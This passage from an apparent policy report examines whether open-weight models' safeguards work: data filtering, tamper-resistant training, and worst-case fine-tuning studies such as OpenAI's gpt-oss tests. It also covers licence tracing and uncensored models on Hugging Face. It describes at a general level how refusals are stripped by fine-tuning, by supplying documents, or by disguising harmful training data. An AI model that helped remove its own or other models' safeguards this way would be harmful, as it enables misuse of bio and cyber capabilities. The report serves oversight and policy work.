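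Users can also get round the filter without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstracts, because they could still read and reason about text they had never seen. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied texts. The researchers point out that if a model can find a document with a search tool, its user probably could too. But a model that explains a difficult paper to someone who couldn't otherwise follow it may still provide real help.

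O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about hazardous biology. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

Researchers disagree about why the filtered models resisted retraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the resistance. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that removing data is not enough to certify that a model will resist tampering. If they are right, a regulator should not accept a record of what a developer removed as proof of tamper resistance.

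### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin above random guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. They found no significant loss on tests of harmless science, code and prose, though their mathematics results were noisy. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

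The study's most useful lesson for regulators is that a classifier can score well on test documents and still fail to make the trained model safer. Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods on documents written by language models. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of forbidden content, but it was too expensive to run on all the data. They therefore used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored almost as well, and tried adding the large model as a second check. The filter with both checks slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge compared with no filtering. The researchers suspect that real web documents differed too much from the test documents.

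OpenAI's evidence comes from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

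Casper and colleagues cite this comparison as a case of ineffective filtering, but it mainly tests the effect of halving some datasets, which still left the model plenty to learn from. Unlike in O'Brien and colleagues' controlled experiment, the two models also differed in other ways. The comparison does show that a company can cut its biology data, and truthfully report doing so, without making the model noticeably worse at biology.

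### Knowledge, refusals and hacking

Filtering has done worse when the aim was to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues trained models on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, then taught them to refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues recount that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. They also ran their own attacks and found that filtering didn't consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning.

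O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that the difference depends on what the model has to learn. A specialised fact, such as which mutation had a certain effect in a laboratory study, appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to guess it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from ordinary language. A model may also need to see harmful material in training to recognise what it should refuse. The hypothesis fits the results so far.

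Filtering can make refusals easier or harder to teach, depending on the method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they hid individual medical words and phrases from a model during training, it later learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Removing whole documents had the opposite effect, and the model also refused many harmless questions. Rathi and Radford think the model trained with hidden words learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so this method would not let a developer permit one medical subject and forbid another.

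Hacking ability is even harder to filter out. A model has to follow how code handles memory both to find memory errors and to write correct code. Administrators use public notices of software flaws to fix their systems, and attackers can use the same notices to plan attacks. A filter that removed everything useful to attackers would therefore remove much of what programmers need. Casper and colleagues treat as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

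Instead of removing dangerous material, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, direct what the model learns about subjects such as virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity into separate modules during pretraining. Removing a module disables that subject and leaves the rest of the model largely intact. A developer could publish the weights without the cybersecurity module and give the complete model only to approved defenders, though that would still restrict the release of part of the model. The results suggest that some cybersecurity knowledge is separable, but they don't rule out that a strong programming model without the module could work out new attacks from ordinary code.

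### Larger effects and cheap reversal in 2026

Filters miss some hazardous text because it appears in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Removing every document with such a phrase would discard a lot of good data, so Rathi and Radford hid only the relevant tokens.

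The largest models tested had 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, hiding tokens left a model about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. Labelling errors reduced the benefit considerably, though a more aggressive filter could compensate if the developer accepted some loss of general ability.

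Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Models with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after ordinary filtering, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million after their method.

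The method made retraining about 20 times longer, but only from 0.10 million tokens, roughly one novel, to 2.09 million, about 20 novels. Both figures are far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used models of different sizes and different tests. A model may also pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers much faster than the specific facts in a quiz. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum level of tamper resistance would have to specify the test, because the same kind of filter can look durable or fragile depending on what testers measure.

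Specialised biology models give the clearest evidence on deliberately omitting training data. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and some already exclude sensitive data from training. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. ESM3's developers left many viral proteins out of the training data for the open version.

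Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter therefore left most legitimate uses intact. However, fine-tuning on the missing data restored most of the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

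Casper and colleagues also report that filtering narrow scientific topics from training data has failed to produce durable safeguards. They cite *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on viral sequences to test whether it could regain the abilities that filtering had removed.

### What small models cannot show

The largest language models in the controlled filtering experiments have 6.9 billion parameters, and Inkling has about 140 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model also had little knowledge of biology, so their experiment can't show how much a filter would reduce the biology knowledge of a model that would otherwise reach expert level.

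Among the smaller models tested, filtering had a stronger effect as model size grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a user supplies. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this concern, although it studied filtering for quality instead of safety. It found that sufficiently large models extracted useful information even from very noisy data. A frontier model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from general biology and chemistry.

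The amount of retraining needed to undo data filtering is equally hard to project. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more retraining relative to their original training, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less. Maiwald and colleagues think reversal could plausibly become expensive for much larger models, but no one has shown this experimentally at frontier scale.

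Finally, all these studies measure danger only indirectly. A model's quiz score or its prediction about a protein doesn't show whether someone could carry out an attack, which also takes practical skill, materials and time. Filtering could halve that score and barely affect what a trained team can do, or it could remove the one piece of help a novice needed.

### What a filtering duty would have to specify

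A law that simply told developers to filter harmful data would achieve little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for specific harms to the future. A developer who did only this could truthfully claim to have filtered for safety even if it had removed no papers on dangerous pathogens.

A useful duty would specify the subjects to remove and cover every stage of training, since the final stage often contains the most scientific text. It would also cover languages other than English, images, and text written by AI models. *Deep Ignorance* used mainly English text, so its 98% recall does not show how well its filter would catch a Chinese or Russian paper on the same subject. The duty should also limit how much harmless science a developer may discard, or cautious companies will publish models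 of little use to doctors and biologists.

A regulator could set a minimum recall for the classifier, but Anthropic's experience shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a safer model. Testing the finished model would be better, including after fine-tuning and with relevant documents supplied. However, Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover that a filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Developers could reduce this risk by testing the filter on smaller models first.

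### Whether an inspector could verify it

Developers' public documents often omit how much data they filtered, so they are not enough for verification. Publishing everything a filter removed would give attackers a convenient collection of dangerous material. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues did not release what they removed. An inspector would therefore need confidential access.

Reading a random sample of the training data wouldn't help much. If a filter leaves 4,000 hazardous documents among 400 million, or one in 100,000, an inspector who reads 10,000 random documents has only about a 10% chance of finding any. A better method is to run an independent classifier over all the data, which should be affordable given how little O'Brien and colleagues' filter cost. The inspector must also know that the data on the developer's servers are the data that trained the model. Nobody can reliably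 reconstruct a training set from the weights, so the developer would have to keep records throughout training.

Testing the model avoids some of these problems. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that an inspector could fine-tune the model on harmless text and test it again. If hazardous knowledge returns, the developer probably suppressed it after pretraining instead of keeping it out of the training data. If it doesn't, the inspector still has to test whether the model can acquire that knowledge through deliberate retraining. A regulator can run such tests on a foreign open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, but only after the weights are published.

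### Controlling the data itself

An attacker can easily undo the effect of filtering because the missing data are usually available elsewhere. Restricting access to the most hazardous datasets would keep them from attackers as well as out of the training data. Attackers would also find it harder to give a filtered model dangerous documents.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort pathogen data by how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the framework would leave most biological data open and protect the rest much as health records are protected now. *Bioinfohazards*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, estimates the controlled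 share at 1%.

Two findings support this approach. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed training data from a viral family to model it well, and did not readily transfer the ability from other families. Controlling data from a few families might therefore block the most dangerous uses without harming research on the others. *ViroBench* (Dong, 2026) found that the diversity of training data mattered more than model size for work on viral genomes. If so, an attacker couldn't easily make up for missing data with a bigger model.

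The main weakness is that much of the relevant data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues say this is true of most data that matter for protein models. Nobody can recall existing copies of that data, just as nobody can recall published weights. Bloomfield and colleagues aim part of their proposal at newly created data, where controls could be much more effective. The benefit would therefore grow over time, provided laboratories in other countries adopted similar rules.

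Controls could also delay urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the proposed levels would have worked early in the pandemic, when scientists everywhere needed data on a new and dangerous virus. A workable system would need a quick way to approve researchers or lower a dataset's level in an emergency.

The alternative is to control the models that learn from the data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends checking users and basing their access on how risky the tool is. This would work even where the data are already public, and would let the provider oversee how people use the tool. For the riskiest biological models, however, managed access would mean restricting release of the weights.

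## Experiments on whether safeguards survive later fine-tuning

Besides filtering training data to limit what a model knows, a developer can train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests or forget a dangerous subject. A law could require developers to make these safeguards durable and require anyone who modifies the model to leave them in place. In the published experiments, some safeguards added after pretraining withstand light retraining, but none has reliably withstood a determined attacker while leaving the model useful.

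### What counts as durable

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) calls a safeguard durable if changing the model's weights cannot remove it, or if removing it this way is significantly harder than usual. The paper compares claims about durability to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model needs to state similar limits, such as which kinds of tampering it covers and how much training the attacker can do.

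Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. In each step, the attacker trains the model on a small batch of examples, which adjusts the weights slightly. The researchers then check how readily the model helps with harmful requests and whether it still performs ordinary tasks well, because an attacker has little use for a model that can't.

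Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so withstanding that many steps can sound more reassuring than it should. They consider it unclear whether anyone can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse, or whether the need to find suitable training data would hold attackers back.

### Training against a simulated attacker

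A handful of steps is enough to undo ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this by rehearsing the attack before release. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats the following steps:

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model to recover the dangerous ability.
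2. The developer measures how far the attack succeeded.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that the same attack would work less well.
4. The same adjustment also preserves the model's performance on harmless material.

The developer minimises *aD* + *bH*, where *D* measures the attackers' average success across the simulated attacks, *H* is the model's error on harmless material, and *a* and *b* set the weight given to each.

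The choice of the measure *D* matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. When they instead used a measure that rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, the model blocked the simulated attacks throughout.

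"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests a method called TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training. The paper assumes that no attacker would spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, since an attacker who could do so could train a new model without safeguards. It reports that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and was far more resistant than 12 other methods that preserved a similar level of general ability.

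Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's internal processing of harmful requests into noise. The developers of RepNoise had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated this test with the same model, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the examples and ran the attack five times. The defence failed in some of these runs. The original test had no randomness, so repeating it would always have given the same result.

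TAR also failed under small changes to the test. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that it could withstand up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, whereas the current version of the TAR paper claims only hundreds. Qi and colleagues accept that both defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. But a regulator who had relied on either developer's own tests in 2024 would have greatly overestimated how well the defence worked.

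### Newer defences

Casper and colleagues find the same problem across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result outside testers have found is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. These figures aren't directly comparable because one step can use dozens of examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. However, a later paper that Casper co-wrote gives both figures in steps.

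*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it useless if anyone trains it on harmful material. All are designed against a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly. The developer has to choose a defence before release, after which an attacker can decide how long to train.

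Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and repeated this at three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT, an automated score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one after fine-tuning.

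The count of 72 makes the defences look more uniformly weak than they were. One defence kept the harmfulness score low throughout on one of the four models, and in several runs the attack also damaged the model's general ability. However, Zloczower and colleagues used a simple attack and did not adapt it to each defence, as a real attacker could.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It counted an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that larger models are no harder to tamper with.

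TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Few developers would publish a model that performs this poorly, and a law that required strong resistance to fine-tuning today might force them to choose between releasing a poor model and releasing none.

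Hossain and colleagues' results are more encouraging for accidental damage. They tried a much weaker attack, in which fine-tuning ran for at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful. This is closer to what might happen if a company fine-tuned a model on data it had not checked carefully. After they tuned the defences for this attack, one defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. None of the tuned defences helped much against the full-strength attack.

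Requiring developers to build in some resistance to fine-tuning could therefore help keep safeguards in place when people adapt a model in good faith. It would do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from people who want them, and a developer who met the requirement could not truthfully tell a regulator that the safeguards were permanent.

### The gap that safeguards conceal

If an attacker can remove a model's refusals, it is important to know what the model can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) defines the "safety gap" as the difference between a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. It estimates dangerous capability by multiplying the share of questions on hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests that it agrees to answer.

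They measured this for Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests when their safeguards were intact, but without safeguards the models complied with up to 95%.

Suppose, to simplify, that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% at every size. The smallest model's estimated capability then rises by about 0.50, from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's by about 0.77, from about 0.04 to 0.81. A regulator who tested only the versions with safeguards would see almost no difference between the two models.

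Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two model families are not enough to establish a general rule. Their measure is also crude, since a model that agreed to every request but guessed every answer would score about 0.25. It is better at showing that refusals hide a model's abilities than at showing how dangerous those abilities are.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

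Tse and colleagues consider worst-case evaluation necessary before open release. The developer has to think about the many versions others could make from the model, and ordinary tests with prompts establish only a minimum for what those versions could do.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is the most detailed public example. OpenAI simulated a skilled team that could not train such a model from scratch but could spend between $1 million and $10 million on computing to modify it. Using its own best training methods, OpenAI trained one version of the model to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The anti-refusal training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general ability.

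For the biology version of gpt-oss, OpenAI added specialised training data and trained the model to use a web browser more effectively. The model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It did well on written questions about biological threats but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

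The version trained for hacking improved very little. OpenAI trained it on 264 practice challenges, but its results on professional-level challenges stayed within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. Most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with its knowledge of security.

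OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study before release and concluded that the modified model fell short of the "High" level. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish.

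OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models in its comparison for biology, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. Other weaknesses of the study could have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger. The training sets were fairly small and the agent software was simple. OpenAI also did not train gpt-oss on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the pretraining data, although it acknowledges that this might have increased the model's abilities.

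### Why the result belongs to August 2025

The study compared gpt-oss with the models of its time. In August 2025, a model worse at hacking than OpenAI's o3 could not do much. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks without human guidance. A developer who now shows that an open model is slightly weaker than the best closed one could still be releasing a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss.

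The "High" level is a more stable standard because it describes what a model can do for an attacker, not how it ranks. But the result of a worst-case evaluation still depends on the methods available at the time. The finding that gpt-oss fell below "High" reflects the methods of 2025, and better agent software might compensate for some of the model's poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

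OpenAI expected the reassurance to be temporary. It thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the "High" level, and that safe releases would then probably require new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. The experiments by Zloczower, Hossain and their colleagues suggest that those methods don't yet work well enough.

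### Tests of newer open models

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example when Casper and colleagues reviewed the field. Dombrowski and colleagues had found in 2025 that Meta said it tested its Llama models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 gave refusal rates only for the model as released, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

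Thinking Machines tested Inkling this way in 2026, but its study was narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training the model to comply with harmful requests, but not training it to be better at biology or hacking. The test is therefore more informative about attackers who remove refusals than about those who spend millions of dollars adding skills.

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on 5 November, announced that customers could immediately fine-tune the company's next model on its servers. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished. This sequence at least puts the testing before the release of the weights, which is irreversible. But announcing a date before the results are in puts pressure on everyone to find that the model is safe, and a week leaves little time to learn from how customers use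 it.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for developers to test how well a model's refusals resist removal before they publish its weights. Experience so far suggests that a compulsory test should meet two conditions. Outside testers should choose their attacks after the developer has finalised the defence, as real attackers can. The developer should also have to report what the model can do once the defence fails, because a good resistance score could otherwise distract from the dangers of the underlying model.

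### Hosted and private fine-tuning

As MacCarthy argues, closed models have a similar weakness, because customers can remove their safeguards by fine-tuning too. Several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite removed safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services. Hosts also cannot rely on inspecting the training data, because researchers have shown that customers can disguise harmful examples well enough to pass automated checks.

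But the host can look for problems by screening the data, testing the finished model and filtering its answers, and it can close the account at any point. Hossain and colleagues add that some defences work only during or after fine-tuning, for example by repairing the safeguards once the customer's training is complete. Whoever controls the fine-tuning has to apply these defences, so a regulator can require a host to use them but cannot make a private user do so.

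Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs in a month and that 20 are malicious. Its data screen catches 14 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless jobs, so employees have about 114 jobs to review. Tests of the finished models catch another three. The last three malicious customers get their models but must use them on the host's servers, where the host keeps records and can cut them off. If the same 20 people train privately, a regulator has no jobs to inspect or accounts to close.

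The host's advantage depends on keeping the weights. If customers can download the fine-tuned model, the host loses control of it just as an open developer would. If the original model is open, a customer the host turns away can download it and do the same training elsewhere. Rules on hosts therefore protect much better against misuse of closed models than of open ones. For open models, they mainly catch people who are careless or who lack the skill or equipment to train a model themselves.

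This also limits what a developer can learn from offering hosted fine-tuning before open release. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer at this stage would usually place few restrictions on training data, to see how people might misuse the model. They think malicious customers would then have little need to hide what they are doing. But a patient attacker who knows the weights will be released in a week has little reason to use the hosted service.

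### Whom a duty to preserve safeguards can bind

The original developer is the easiest party to regulate. Regulators could realistically require it to carry out a worst-case evaluation, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines have shown, but with current methods it cannot guarantee that safeguards will last. If a rule demanded that guarantee, developers would either break it or comply only on paper by choosing a favourable test, as the history of TAR and RepNoise suggests. It would be more honest to require developers to state which attacks the safeguard withstood, for how long and at what cost to the attacker, much as safes are rated.

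It would also be reasonable to require companies that fine-tune a model and sell the result to test refusals before and after their changes and repair any damage. Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, as it did in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Most companies have customers and a reputation to protect, which gives them reason to comply once they know about the problem. The small firm with the sleep chatbot, for example, might only need to be told to run the test.

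Hosts can have the strongest duties because they can see what their customers are doing. The Combating Terrorism Center would also extend obligations to inference providers, the companies that run models for others. These obligations would cover someone who removes a model's refusals and then offers it through a commercial service, even if they fine-tuned the model in private.

A duty on people who modify models would miss some private users. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, since they can get round safeguards with far fewer resources by manipulating prompts or the model's internal workings as it runs. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, an attack on the internal workings weakened the safeguards, though less effectively than retraining did. A law could forbid both retraining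 and these other methods, but the authorities could rarely enforce it against someone who uses them at home and tells nobody.

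## What happens after release: evidence from model repositories and AI services

Current laws put few duties on the sites that distribute open models, and no built-in safeguard has reliably withstood a determined attacker. The effects of release therefore depend largely on what people do with a model after downloading it. Researchers can observe some of this activity because many people who modify models publish the results on the same repositories as the originals, and some offenders advertise or share what they make. Researchers cannot count the models that people modify and run in private, so figures for misuse are usually lower bounds.

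### Whether conditions travel with the weights

A developer can attach conditions to a model through its licence, which states what users may legally do, or through an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden purposes. Both usually appear in the model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights. When someone fine-tunes the model and uploads the result, the model's abilities carry over with the weights, but the conditions stay visible only if that person restates them.

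Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They listed all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, names and documentation to work out which models derive from which, and found 1,033,781 such links. They then used a program to search the licences for ethical restrictions, such as bans on surveillance or military use. It correctly classified 95% of 200 test licences. They also traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models that had such restrictions.

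The share of descendant models with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 modifications. At that rate, about 59% would still have one after one modification, 35% after two and 20% after three. The pattern was roughly the same in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public documents which conditions apply to a model. An outsider could do so for 38% of models after one step, for more than half at some of the next few steps, and for only 9% after seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because that is where the share first falls below 20%. The term makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since most models already fail the test after one step.

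A missing licence doesn't cancel anyone's legal obligations, as Xu and colleagues point out. But it can prevent an honest company from finding the conditions it has to follow. For example, a firm that builds on a third-generation model may never learn that the original developer prohibited medical use. Missing licences mainly affect people who would have complied, because criminals would ignore the conditions anyway.

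Licence information survives better in ordinary software than in AI models. Xu and colleagues scored the licences of Python packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on packages with a strict licence. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 after two dependency steps, then mostly levelled off. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a model's weights don't identify the models it was built from. The comparison between software and models is rough because the measures differ.

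Repositories could require better records, and Xu and colleagues simulated different rules for models with no clear licence. A rule that these models inherit their ancestors' conditions would not move the horizon if it were applied to fewer than half of them. Many have no ancestor with clear conditions. If every uploader had to declare a licence, and models with nothing to inherit counted as restricted, applying the rule to three-quarters of the models with no clear licence would move the horizon to about 20 steps on average. Part of this improvement is artificial, because the rule treats models as restricted when their developers may never have wanted restrictions.

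Many popular models have no use restrictions to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy. About 61% used permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT.

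Permissive licences can also conflict with a developer's use policy. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use and share the model, so a developer may be unable to enforce a ban on certain uses published on a separate web page. For example, Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't mention it. Chae and colleagues add that copyright may not protect weights at all, which would weaken any licence based on it. They recommend licences written for open-weight models that include the use policy, along with a standard safety card that lists the earlier models a model was built from.

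### Models with their safeguards removed

Some people deliberately remove safeguards from open-weight models and publish the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original language models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Producers uploaded about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

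However, convenience seems to have affected use more than the number of uploads did. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the new tool appeared, while Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command, was maturing. Repositories and similar services may therefore considerably influence casual use, even though they can't make a model disappear.

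Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so closing a few accounts could remove many more files than pursuing the thousand or more producers. The benefit might not last, because compression is largely automated and others could take over the work. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its models still exist elsewhere.

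Estimates of the number of uncensored models vary with the method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) began with 17,104 candidate models on Hugging Face and, according to 10a Labs, identified about 11,000 as uncensored. In its own study, 10a Labs used a single language model to classify candidates, did not check the results against human judgement, and left out ModelScope and other Chinese sites.

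These counts don't measure harm. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The rest, which include general chatbots and tools for processing documents, could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A novelist or security tester may have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

### How repositories moderate and trace models

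Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that models are hard to moderate because they can contain harmful content and are open-ended tools. Moderators can't judge a model's weights by looking at them, as they can a photograph, because weights are a long list of numbers. In practice, they depend heavily on the model's title, description and sample images.

Makers can easily hide a harmful model by saying nothing about it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models on eight sites up to May 2026 and found 23,947 that their makers openly advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. The count includes models that may be legal. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images, which are legal in many countries, and more than a third copied protected characters or other intellectual property.

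More than 8,300 of these models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy and links to files stored on other sites, including Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, most of which had no model card or an empty one. Hugging Face has fairly strict rules, but it relies heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does.

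Wang and colleagues recommend that repositories share lists of banned models. A repository can calculate a hash, a short code that identifies a file, and use it to find exact copies even if someone has renamed them. But fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash. Comparing the weights directly can often show that two models derive from the same original, although the repository needs both files and the computing power to compare them.

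Xu and colleagues' method of reconstructing a model's ancestry works well when modifiers leave clues. On a sample of 417 repositories, it recovered about 94% of the links that a language model had found in the same documents. It can't recover a link if the modifier left no trace of it. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest putting signatures in the weights or recording each modification in a registry, but they consider these methods immature. A malicious modifier would also have an incentive to remove the signature and avoid the registry.

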